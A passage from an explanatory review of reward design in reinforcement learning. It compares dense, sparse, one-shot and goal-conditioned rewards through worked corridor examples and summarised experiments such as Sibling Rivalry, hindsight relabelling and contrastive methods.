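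The estimate starts at zero and its intermediate values cancel, as the potentials do in shaping, so the dense rewards add up to exactly the sparse reward. Without discounting, every sequence of measurements had the same return under both rewards. The agent with the dense reward learned quickly and performed almost as well as one whose reward used exact probabilities. The performance of the agent with the sparse reward collapsed after its initial period of random exploration.

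The learning algorithm is a more likely cause than spatial sparsity, which is unlikely because even randomly chosen measurements gave the agent a fair amount of information. The algorithm estimated the value of each choice partly from its estimate for the next one, so the final reward had to pass back through a chain of uncertain estimates. Lim and colleagues describe their method as sensitive to its settings, and a different algorithm might have learned from the sparse reward.

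### When the sparse reward catches up

The crystal-turning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* learned more slowly from a sparse reward than from a dense one but ended at the same level. Its dense reward for step t was

100 × (d_before − d_after) / (d₀√t)

where d is the angle to the nearest target orientation and d₀ is that angle at the start of the episode. Turning towards the target gave a positive reward and turning away gave a negative one. The same amount of progress earned less later in the episode, which encouraged the agent to finish quickly.

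The task was probably easy enough for the agent to succeed by chance. The researchers compared the rewards on a cubic crystal, which has several equivalent target orientations. In one move, the agent could turn the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes, and it had to get within 5 degrees of a target. The sparse reward's step penalty may also have made the search more systematic. The two rewards might not have led to equal performance in the end with a less symmetrical crystal or a smaller tolerance.

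Whether partial credit helps can depend on the learner, even on the same task. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), language models learned to put the parts of a document in order. One reward gave partial credit, and the other gave 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. On a test of long-text abilities, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored similarly with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M scored much lower with the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers suspect that successes were too rare for stable training, but they did not test this.

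### Why some dense rewards are better than others

Sowerby and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning speed can vary widely among rewards with the same optimal policy. They used a small grid with a goal and a lava square, in which the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They generated about 10 million reward functions by giving each square a random value between −1 and 1, and only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal. They then ran Q-learning with each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps and found large differences in how often the agent's preferred action matched the intended one.

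The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, may affect learning speed. When the gap is small, a small error in the agent's estimates can make the wrong action look best. In cell 0 of the corridor, the arrival reward makes moving right worth 0.656 and staying worth 0.590, a gap of 0.066. The distance-based reward, divided by 5 so that it also stays between −1 and 1, gives a gap of 0.82.

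Sowerby and colleagues also measured how far ahead the agent has to look. They defined a reward's "subjective discount" as the lowest value to which the discount factor can be reduced without changing the optimal policy. With the corridor's distance-based reward, moving right is still the best action at a factor of 0, because the next reward is higher. The arrival reward needs a factor above 0, and at 0.1 the action gap in cell 0 is only 0.00009. They therefore also required a gap of at least 0.01 when they designed rewards. Agents usually learned faster from the random rewards that had a low subjective discount.

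They next tested several rewards on a chain of 60 states, with the start and goal at opposite ends. The action gap was 0.0485 with the step penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward, and the agent learned faster with the penalty. The larger gap can't explain the faster learning, because the penalty is equivalent to the goal reward multiplied by 20, plus shaping that leaves the gap unchanged. If Q-learning's estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 20 multiplies all the estimates by 20 too, so the agent makes the same choices. The advantage must come from how the penalty directs the agent towards untried actions.

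Adding more rewards along the chain did not always help. Sowerby and colleagues began with a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, then made every third state a subgoal with a slightly better reward of −0.7. The agent learned more slowly than it had without subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. They also tried two rewards that gave every state its own value, and the agent learned much more slowly with the one whose action gap was close to zero.

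The better rewards came from an optimisation method that requires the intended policy and the probability of each outcome of every move. A designer who knows both has already solved the task, so the method is more useful for studying what makes a reward easy to learn from than for designing one. The experiments used small environments and mostly a single algorithm.

### Starting sparse and adding guidance later

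A dense reward can guide an agent so strongly that it sees little of its environment. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *From Sparse to Dense* by training agents on a sparse reward first and adding potential-based shaping later. The potential was higher when the agent was closer to the goal. This kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy under the right conditions, although their published algorithm doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends.

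They switched rewards after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training, and compared the results with those of agents that had one reward throughout. They also tried the reverse order, starting with the dense reward. The table gives scores for four of their tasks, each averaged over at least six runs. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense, at 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12 | Best dense to sparse |
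|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Moving a cart with a pole to a goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0 |
| Finding a goal in a cluttered 3D room | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 17.6 |

A sparse-to-dense schedule gave the best result in each task. It also did best in a first-person maze with wall textures that the agents had not seen in training. In the robot-arm task, the sparse reward never led to success when used alone, but the time agents spent on it before the switch still seems to have helped, perhaps because they collected more varied experience.

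The gains depended heavily on when the switch happened. With the robot arm, the two earlier switches were hardly better than using the dense reward throughout. In the spacecraft task, the middle switch scored less than half as much as either reward alone, and its results varied greatly between runs. Comparing the best of three schedules with a single dense-only result also favours the schedules, because three results give more chances of a high score than one.

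Park and colleagues propose that the switch leads the network to a "wide minimum", where small changes to its parameters don't make the training loss much worse. Such networks often generalise better. On their measure, where lower means wider, agents trained with the best robot-arm schedule scored 0.61 and dense-only agents scored 0.67. But sparse-only agents, which never succeeded, scored 0.09. A wide minimum is therefore not enough for a good policy, and the experiments don't establish that it caused the improvement.

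Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that they had no automatic way to choose when to switch rewards. Without one, a designer has to train agents with several switching times, which can use up the training time the schedule was meant to save.

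## What do agents learn when they are paid for closeness, or paid only once?

A reward for being close to the goal guides an agent before it first succeeds, but it also makes places near the goal valuable in themselves. The agent may then earn more reward by staying near the goal than by reaching it. A reward that the agent can collect only once avoids this problem, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do afterwards.

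### Waiting next to the goal

Suppose the corridor's reward for entering a cell is 1/(1 + distance), where the distance is the number of cells left to the goal. The reward is 0.2 in cell 1, 0.5 in cell 4 and 1 in cell 5, and arrival ends the episode. An agent in cell 4 can finish and get 1, or it can stay there and get 0.5 on every step, which is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

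The best policy is therefore to walk to cell 4 and wait there forever. From cell 0, this has a return of 4.34, compared with 1.72 for walking to the goal. The agent finishes only if the total reward for arriving is more than 5, or more than 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

This mistake is easy to miss because the goal has the highest reward of any cell. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study made a similar error when they judged each state by itself. Here, reaching the goal gives the agent a slightly larger reward once but ends the episode, so the agent gets no reward from later steps. If the episode continued after arrival, staying in cell 5 would be worth 10, and the agent would go there.

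Another solution is to reward closeness only once, when the attempt is over. *GTAGym* (2026), a set of video-game tasks, does this for an agent that has to walk to a destination. Success gives 1, or 0.9 if the agent takes more than 100 rounds. Failure gives at most 0.3, depending on how much of the distance the agent has covered by the time it stops. Success is therefore worth at least three times as much as failure, and the agent earns nothing extra by waiting near the destination. However, the agent gets only one number for the whole attempt, which makes credit assignment harder.

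Agents can also learn to wait when waiting isn't the best policy. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to find a place from which it could see a target. On each step, the robot received up to 0.2 for facing towards the target, minus a penalty of 0.05. During training, it often kept turning on the spot until time ran out.

With the published values, a robot that faced the target for 99 steps would collect 14.85 and then lose 10 for running out of time, leaving about 5 before discounting. Success alone gave 10, so finishing was better. But hitting an obstacle ended the episode with a penalty of 10, so a robot that hadn't yet learned to avoid obstacles could earn more by staying where it was.

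Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each step on which the robot had stayed in a small area for more than three steps. Standing still and facing the target then gave a net reward of −0.35 per step. They describe the penalty as effective, but they observed this during development, not in a controlled comparison.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent that stops short of the goal is exploiting the reward or lacks the skill to finish. *RDA* (2026), which describes a system for designing rewards, includes a record of a simulated agent pushing a box towards a destination. The reward for closeness rose to about 0.919 by step 312 and stayed there. The agent remained crouched against the box and never received the reward for success. It may have been collecting the closeness reward, like the agent waiting in cell 4, or it may not have learned to put the box in its final position.

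### Leaving early

If the agent is penalized for distance instead of rewarded for closeness, it has no reason to wait. Under the corridor's distance-based reward, staying in cell 4 gives −1 per step, or −10 in total, while finishing gives 0. But the agent is now penalized at every step before the goal, so it may do best to end the episode in some other way.

Suppose there is an exit beside cell 0 that ends the episode with a reward of 0. Walking to cell 5 costs 9.049 on the way. If arriving there gives a bonus R and ends the episode, the return for the walk is

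−9.049 + 0.9⁴ × R.

This is above 0 only if R is more than about 13.8. With a smaller bonus, the best policy is to leave at once. The designer could instead penalise the exit, but without a goal bonus the penalty would have to be more than 9.049. In a robot task, the exit might be a fall or a collision that ends the episode.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied both problems in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's recorded actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward when its actions look more like the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

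They show how the positive version can favour a detour. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent gets about 0.3 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0.477 for moving to the goal, and nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert exactly gives a return of 0.77, while going back to state 1 once before finishing gives 1.06.

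A positive reward can also produce good behaviour without containing any information about the task. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot using a classifier that always gave a probability of 0.5, so the reward was the same positive number on every step. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score because it received more reward by staying upright longer. The positive reward failed completely on robot-arm tasks that the agent had to finish quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

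*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong an episode "survival bias" and the tendency to end it early "termination bias". Both arise because the reward after an episode ends is implicitly 0, which is worse than a series of positive rewards and better than a series of negative ones.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* solves this problem by learning a reward for the time after the episode ends, as if the agent stayed in its final state forever. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. The method has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways and only some count as success. If most of the return comes from the final state, the agent may not learn to tell a good ending from a bad one.

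### After the agent reaches the goal

If the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, what it should do next depends on when it can earn the reward again. The table compares three rules for giving a reward of 1 at the goal, cell 5. The agent starts in cell 0 and walks straight there, then either stays or repeatedly steps out and back in.

| When cell 5 gives a reward | Return for staying | Return for stepping out and back in |
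|---|---|---|
| On every step the agent spends there | 6.561 | 3.453 |
| On every entry from another cell | 0.656 | 3.453 |
| On the first entry only | 0.656 | 0.656 |

Only the reward for every entry gives the agent a reason to leave and come back. With the one-shot reward, the agent's behaviour after arrival depends on the learning algorithm. For example, if Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, the estimates for actions after the reward stay at zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

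A designer who wants the agent to stop at the goal has to add a further term to the one-shot reward, and in the corridor a penalty of 0.01 per move would be enough. The best route to cell 5 would not change, but staying there would be the only optimal behaviour after arrival.

One-shot rewards can also limit how much an agent collects near a goal. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to travel through London, Paris and New York using Google Street View. The agents moved between panoramic photographs about 10 metres apart and had to reach a series of destinations, which they did by coming within 100 metres of each one. Between 200 and 100 metres away, an agent received an early reward of

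(200 − d)/100 × the reward for arriving,

where d is the distance in metres. At 150 metres, for example, this was half the reward for arriving. The agent could collect the early reward only once at each panorama, and only while its distance to the goal was falling. The researchers added these conditions so that the agent wouldn't stay near the destination collecting early rewards.

The early rewards could still add up to much more than the reward for arriving. On a direct approach with a panorama every 10 metres, the agent would collect 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 of that reward, or 4.5 times that reward in total. But it couldn't collect them again by circling, and arriving gave it a new destination with new rewards.

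Mirowski and colleagues found that agents learned more easily when the early rewards began further from the destination. They still chose a small radius for these rewards, and made the task easier by starting training with nearby destinations. The agent's network received the previous reward as an input, so they were concerned that with a larger radius the agent might learn to follow rising rewards instead of using the description of its destination.

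### Why a one-shot reward needs memory

A one-shot reward needs an extra bit in the state to record whether the agent has collected it. Without that bit, an agent that moves from cell 4 to cell 5 four times in an episode gets an average reward of 0.25 for the move, although the reward is 1 the first time and 0 after that.

With a single goal, this causes little trouble, because moving right is the best action before the reward and does no harm afterwards. Now suppose there is a one-shot reward of 1 at each end of the corridor, and the agent starts in cell 2. The best plan is to go to cell 0 first and then to cell 5. The rewards arrive on the second and seventh moves, for a return of

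0.9 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.431.

The agent has to move left in cell 1 on the way out and right in the same cell on the way back. A policy that always takes the same action in a given cell can't do both, so its return is at most 0.9. Choosing at random in some cells would eventually get the agent to both ends, but usually more slowly.

The agent can follow the best plan if its state also records which rewards it has already collected. There are four possibilities (neither, left only, right only, or both), so the six cells become 24 combined states. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on such problems, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove point out that designers often want to reward behaviour over time, but that rewards in the standard model depend only on the current state.

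*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method for adding this memory. A reward machine, like the earlier one that tracked gold and platinum, has a finite number of internal states and changes state when certain events happen.

The policy receives the agent's cell and the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy has the same expected return in this combined problem as in the original, so adding the memory doesn't change the task.

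A reward machine needs only one state for an ordinary reward, but each additional one-shot reward can double the number of states. Ten one-shot rewards that the agent can collect in any order need up to 1,024 states. A reward machine also can't represent a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a place if that number has no upper limit.

### When the straight line goes through a wall

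A distance-based reward can mislead an agent when the distance doesn't match the length of the route it has to take. Suppose the corridor is bent into a U, with cells 0, 1 and 2 in the bottom row and cells 3, 4 and 5 running back above them. A wall separates the rows except between cells 2 and 3. Cell 5 is now directly above cell 0, at a straight-line distance of 1, but the agent still needs five moves to get from cell 0 to cell 5.

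If the reward on each step is minus the straight-line distance, the first move away from cell 0 makes the reward worse. The distance rises to 2.24 in cell 2 before it starts to fall. Over an endless episode, walking to cell 5 and staying there is still optimal, with a return of −5.78 compared with −10 for staying in cell 0. But if the episode stops after eight steps, staying in cell 0 is slightly better, at −5.70.

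Trott, Zheng and colleagues studied this problem in *Keeping Your Distance* (2019). Their reward for an attempt was 1 if the agent ended at the goal, and otherwise minus the distance remaining at the end. Reaching the goal was always best, but training could get stuck at a local optimum, a place where every small change in behaviour makes the result worse. In the bent corridor, cell 0 is a local optimum because ending in cell 1 or cell 2 gives a lower reward.

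Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt then treats the other's final position as a place to avoid. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise

min(0, distance to the other attempt's final position − distance to the goal).

The next table shows how this changes the rewards in the bent corridor when the other attempt has ended in cell 0.

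| Cell where the attempt ends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | −1 | −1.41 | −2.24 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sibling Rivalry reward | −1 | −0.41 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the plain reward, the agent has to pass through cells with lower rewards to reach the goal, whereas with Sibling Rivalry the reward never falls along the route. If most attempts end in cell 0, an attempt that goes further along the corridor now gets a higher reward than the others.

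The algorithm also trains on the attempt that ended closer to the goal only if that attempt reached the goal or the two attempts ended near each other. In other cases, training on it could pull the policy back to the local optimum. When one attempt reaches the goal, the two distances in the other's reward are equal and cancel out. A failed attempt then gets 0 and a successful one gets 1, so the reward becomes the original sparse reward as the agent improves.

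Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in a maze where the agent controlled a moving point and in a U-shaped maze where it controlled a simulated four-legged robot. They trained five agents with each method. None of the agents trained with the plain distance reward reached the goal in either maze, and in the point maze they kept going to the same dead end. All the agents trained with Sibling Rivalry reached the goal. With a sparse reward and a bonus for exploring, one of five agents reached it in the point maze and two of five in the robot maze.

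A distance-based reward can also create a local optimum where no wall blocks the way. In another task, the agent had to copy a pattern by switching squares on and off in a 13 × 13 grid. The distance was the number of squares that didn't match the pattern. Early in training, when the agent acted almost at random, switching a square on usually made the match worse, so the agent learned not to switch squares at all. Agents that had to build structures from blocks in the video game Minecraft also stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes when trained with the plain distance reward.

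Sibling Rivalry solved both of these tasks, but other methods could also learn the grid task. One was an algorithm that reuses old experience and keeps trying random actions, when it received rewards throughout the episode. Part of the problem was therefore how the original algorithm responded to early failures. Sibling Rivalry can be used only if the designer can run pairs of complete attempts and control their starting conditions.

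A simpler solution is to measure the distance along a route that the agent can take. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) uses this distance to train an agent to navigate inside buildings. On each step, the agent receives the reduction in walking distance minus a time penalty of 0.0001, and it gets 2.5 for reaching the goal. Without the distance term, the agent failed completely. Calculating the reward during training requires a map of the building, but the trained agent doesn't need one.

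Rewarding an agent for reducing walking distance still doesn't guarantee an efficient search. *Think before Go* (2026) reports that such an agent can easily start moving back and forth over a short range in a confusing corridor. The positive and negative rewards roughly cancel, so the agent loses little apart from time.

When a map is unavailable, a designer may choose not to penalise the agent for moving away from the goal. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this with a robot arm that has to reach around pillars. The arm receives a bonus when its distance to the goal falls and no extra penalty when the distance rises. This reduces the penalty for detours, but the same kind of bonus made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go round in circles. The robot arm's reward also includes the negative distance at every step, so extra movement is penalised.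 A one-time bonus for reaching the goal helps offset the penalty for a detour.

### Comparing the rewards on the same tasks

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) compared sparse, distance-based and one-shot rewards on the same tasks in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*. They were mainly interested in agents that learn over one long lifetime without being reset to a starting position. They also wanted to know whether changing the training environment could help more than changing the reward.

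Four of their tasks took place in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent saw only the area around it and could carry one object at a time.

- In hunting, it had to pick up an axe and then catch a deer.
- In scavenging, it had to find food while avoiding predators.
- In salad-making, it had to collect lettuce and carrots and combine them.
- In the factory task, it had to get wood and metal from workers and combine them to make an axe.

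In the fifth task, the agent moved through a continuous space, collecting green spheres and avoiding poisonous red ones.

The sparse reward was 100 each time the agent completed the task. The other rewards added the following amounts.

| Reward | Added to the 100 for completing the task |
|---|---|
| Distance-based | −0.01 × the distance to the next subgoal on each step, and 1 for interacting with a resource, such as picking it up |
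| One-shot | 1 for the first interaction with a resource, and −100 for dropping it |
| Subgoal | 1 for interacting with a resource |

The alternative to these rewards was "environment shaping", which made the world easier at the start of training. In the hunting task, for example, some of the deer initially walked towards the agent. As the agent caught these, only the deer that ran away were left. Agents trained in these easier worlds received either the sparse reward or the subgoal reward.

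Co-Reyes and colleagues trained 10 agents per method, each with a different random seed, then tested them on 100 new tasks in the original environment, without the extra help. The agents trained with environment shaping did best on every task, with the clearest advantage in hunting and the factory. One likely reason is that they found their first reward sooner. In the factory task, an agent acting at random took an average of 407 steps to get its first sparse reward in the easier world and 908 in the original one.

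The researchers also gave examples of what individual agents learned. In the hunting task, an agent with the distance-based reward went to the axe and then to the deer, but didn't interact with either. An agent with the one-shot reward picked up the axe and then stood still. In the factory task, another agent with the one-shot reward picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again. None of the three completed its task within the 100 steps allowed. An agent trained with environment shaping completed the factory task in 15 steps.

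The researchers attribute these failures to biases in the rewards. The distance-based reward encourages the agent to stay close to resources, but its values don't make that the best policy. The largest distance on the grid is 14 moves, which carries a penalty of 0.14 per step, or 14 over 100 steps, while completing the task once gives 100. The agent's visit to the deer is also hard to explain if the axe remained the next subgoal until the agent picked it up.

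Standing still with the axe makes more sense. The agent had already collected the bonus for picking it up, and dropping it would bring a penalty of 100. An agent that hadn't learned how to catch a deer had little to gain from further actions, and might drop the axe if it kept trying them.

The behaviour with the metal is much harder to explain. Under the stated rules, each drop carried a penalty of 100 and picking the metal up again earned nothing. The agent's network had no memory, so the agent may not have been able to tell whether it had already collected the bonus, but an expected bonus of 1 wouldn't make up for a penalty of 100. Another possible factor is that agents combine objects by dropping one onto another. If the penalty also applied then, it would have cancelled the reward for making an axe. Either way, the example doesn't show that a one-shot reward by itself makes an agent pick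 up and drop things repeatedly.

The penalty also makes the comparison a weaker test of one-shot rewards, because no condition used a first-time bonus alone. The best-performing method changed the agent's learning environment, so we can't infer from its success which reward form would work best in an unchanged environment.

In another test, agents had to make an axe in a more maze-like grid with walls. The results fit the earlier ones on straight-line distance more closely. Without resets, agents with the distance-based reward got stuck in corners and spent much of their time there. Agents trained with the one-shot reward or environment shaping moved around more of the grid, and environment shaping again had the best results. When the researchers regularly returned the agents to a starting position, agents moved more widely under all the methods.

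### Small rewards and penalties that stop learning

A more recent experiment separates some of the effects that *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* combined. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent an agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent had to discover it by making mistakes and then remember it.

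The researchers compared four rewards, using five kinds of neural network with memory and 10 random seeds for each. All four gave 1 for success. The table shows the range of average success rates across the five networks, without any exploration bonus.

| Reward added to the 1 for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14–20% |
| 0.1 for forward progress along the path | 26–75% |
| About 0.0008 for re-entering a known square | 2–7% |
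| A penalty of about 0.0078 for each step off the path | 0% |

The reward for re-entering known squares was too small to change the optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.995, collecting it on every step forever would give a discounted return of only 0.16. But the agents collected this small, reliable reward and rarely learned to reach the goal. In the corridor, going in and out becomes the best policy if the reward for re-entry is large enough, but here a much smaller reward was enough to disrupt learning.

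The penalty didn't change the optimal policy either, because an agent that has learned the path never has to step off it. Until then, though, the agent has to risk the penalty to find the path. By the end of training, the agents had mostly stopped leaving the path, and they used all 128 steps of each episode moving among squares they had learned were safe. This resembles the behavior of the hunting agent that stood still after picking up the axe, and supports the idea that a penalty can stop an agent from trying the actions it needs to learn.

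Adding a bonus for unfamiliar observations restored most of the lost performance. One such bonus got the agents exploring again even though it was only 0.3 times the size of the per-step penalty.

The harm also depended on the environment. In a second task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it when choosing between two branches later. Neither a penalty for each move nor a small reward for re-entering known squares caused a similar collapse. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a safe place where the agent could avoid the penalty indefinitely.

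The improvement from rewarding progress qualifies *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*'s case against reward shaping. Extra rewards helped when they directed the agent along the correct path, which rewards based on straight-line distance often don't do. But the designer had to know where the invisible path was to calculate them.

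## What changes when an agent is given a goal to reach instead of a reward?

In goal-conditioned learning, the agent receives a goal as an input and succeeds when it reaches a state that matches the goal. The designer doesn't have to know how to reach the goal or invent a reward for progress, but matching the goal still acts as a reward. Researchers usually pair goals with special learning algorithms, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the goal itself.

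### One policy for many goals

*Goal-Conditioned Q-learning as Knowledge Distillation* (Levine and Feizi, 2023) defines a goal as something that affects the rewards in an episode but not how the environment responds to actions. In the corridor with a random target cell, moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2 whatever the target is. An agent can therefore use what it learned while pursuing one target to pursue another.

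Reaching a goal can also be described as a probability. Suppose the corridor episode has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step. If the agent walks straight to cell 5 and stays there, the chance that it is in cell 5 when the episode stops is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. This equals the return from the reward for every step at the goal, multiplied by 0.1. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the two descriptions are equivalent in general. An agent that maximises its chance of being at the goal is therefore maximising a reward that favours arriving early and staying.

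### Turning failures into successes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way for agents to learn from attempts that fail to reach their goal. It gives the analogy of a hockey player whose shot goes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Suppose the corridor agent aims for cell 5 but has only three steps, and it moves to cell 1, stays there, then moves to cell 2. With the step-penalty reward, it gets −1 each time. The algorithm stores these steps with cell 5 as the goal, then stores them again with cell 2 as the goal and the rewards recalculated as −1, −1 and 0. The agent trains on both versions, so it learns how to reach cell 2 even though it learns little about reaching cell 5. As it improves, it reaches more distant cells, and the algorithm uses those as goals in the same way.

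This works only with an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen under a different policy. The designer also needs a rule for deciding which goal each state satisfies.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a string of bits. Each action flipped one bit, and the agent got a reward of −1 per step until the string matched a random target. A string of 40 bits has more than a trillion possible values, so random flipping almost never succeeds. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised that limit to 50.

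A simulated robot arm then had to learn to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. For lifting, though, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. Both versions had the same sparse reward and the same goals as input, so the comparison isolates the effect of relabelling but doesn't test whether giving the agent a goal helps.

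In another experiment, every episode had the same goal. Relabelling still helped greatly, but the agent learned faster when the goals varied. Practising other goals can therefore be useful even when the designer cares about only one. Simple distance-based rewards failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, probably because pushing it the wrong way brought a penalty.

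Levine and Feizi point out that relabelling requires the algorithm to know the rule for success so that it can recalculate the rewards. They also note that the method doesn't directly fit a task where the agent may reach any goal on a long list, because the agent's final position doesn't determine which list to store.

Random outcomes cause a third problem. Suppose a jump from cell 0 lands in cell 5 one time in ten and otherwise drops the agent into a pit. The algorithm relabels each jump with the place it landed as the goal, so in the relabelled data for cell 5, the jump always works. The agent may then overestimate its chances of reaching cell 5, even though the original records still include the failures.

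### Learning which states come later

Contrastive methods train a classifier, without calculating a reward, to recognise which states tend to follow which actions. The policy then chooses actions that tend to lead to the goal.

In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the algorithm takes a state and action from a recorded attempt and pairs them with a state the agent reached later in that attempt. It also pairs them with a state from a random point in the data. One neural network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the later state. Training makes the two lists more similar for the real pairs and less similar for the random ones. If training is perfect, the similarity score is

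f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding the agent in state g at a random later time after it takes action a in state s, and p(g) is the chance of finding it there overall.

For example, suppose cell 5 makes up 10% of all later states in the data, 40% of those after moving right from cell 4, and 20% of those after staying in cell 4. Moving right scores log(40%/10%), or 1.39, and staying scores log(20%/10%), or 0.69, so an agent with cell 5 as its goal moves right. The 10% is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice.

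The data come from an agent pursuing many different goals, so the scores reflect its average behaviour, not what it would do when aiming for cell 5. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the method improves the policy if the algorithm discards some of the misleading examples. In practice, this filter could make performance worse, so they left it out of their main experiments.

One study compared a contrastive method with hindsight relabelling and two other goal-conditioned methods on robot-arm and navigation tasks. Only the contrastive method learned to move an object from one bin to another. From camera images, it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts at this task and at pushing, while the other three made no progress on either. All four had the same goals and no hand-made reward, so the differences come from the learning algorithms.

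### One goal for a group of agents

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave a group of agents one goal. Their method, Independent CRL, trains one contrastive network and one policy for all the agents, but each agent acts on its own observations. Dividing credit among the agents is a separate problem.

Their main tests were simulated battles based on the video game StarCraft II, where the goal was for the enemies' total health to reach zero. They compared the method with IPPO and MAPPO, two multi-agent versions of the widely used algorithm PPO. Both received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The table shows the highest average win rate each method reached during training, over five runs. The numbers in a battle's name are unit counts, so in 3s_v_5z three units face five.

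| Battle | Independent CRL | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| 8m | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_v_5z | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6h_v_8z | 100% | 0% | 0% |

MASER, which was designed for sparse rewards and creates subgoals for each agent, won 1% of the 2s3z battles. The advantage was smaller when the units and starting positions were random. MAPPO ended with a better policy in battles with five agents, and Independent CRL did better with ten.

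In another task, four agents each controlled one leg of a robot that had to walk to a given point. With Independent CRL, the robot spent about 271 of 1,000 steps within half a metre of the point, compared with 7 for IPPO. In a game of tag with six pursuers, Independent CRL scored about three times as much as IPPO, but their scores were closer with three pursuers.

In the battles, the reward and the goal both described a win, but the methods learned from it in different ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the goal format. Independent CRL also learned from every total of enemy health it encountered, so partial damage was informative even before the first win. To check how much this mattered, Nimonkar and colleagues repeated the 2s3z battle using an agent's entire observation as the goal, with enemy health set to zero and the other values copied from an arbitrary moment. Independent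 CRL did even better, so it didn't depend on someone picking out enemy health.

The agents given a goal also explored in a more organised way. Before their first win in 2s3z, they tried several ways of running away, then began to stand still and shoot. The IPPO agents behaved almost randomly throughout. Nimonkar and colleagues know of no theory that explains the organised exploration.

### Comparing goals with hand-made rewards

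A goal has an obvious advantage over a reward that the agent never receives. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) made a harder test by comparing goals with dense rewards in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*. PPO makes an action more likely if it leads to better results than the policy's average in that state. Their method, CPPO, keeps this rule but measures results with contrastive scores instead of rewards. It learns from its current policy's attempts, so it doesn't need to store old experience.

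CPPO significantly outperformed earlier contrastive methods on 14 of the 18 tasks tested, with ten runs per task. In grid-world navigation, for instance, its normalised score was 0.995, compared with 0.702 for the earlier method. It did worse in single-agent robot control, scoring 0.806 against 0.916.

CPPO matched or beat PPO with hand-made rewards on 12 of the 18 tasks. PPO did better on tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a robot's speed. One of CPPO's better results was on Connector, a puzzle in which agents draw paths across a grid without crossing each other. Both methods solved about 91% of puzzles with three agents. With 23 agents on a larger grid, CPPO solved 10.7% and PPO solved 0.6%.

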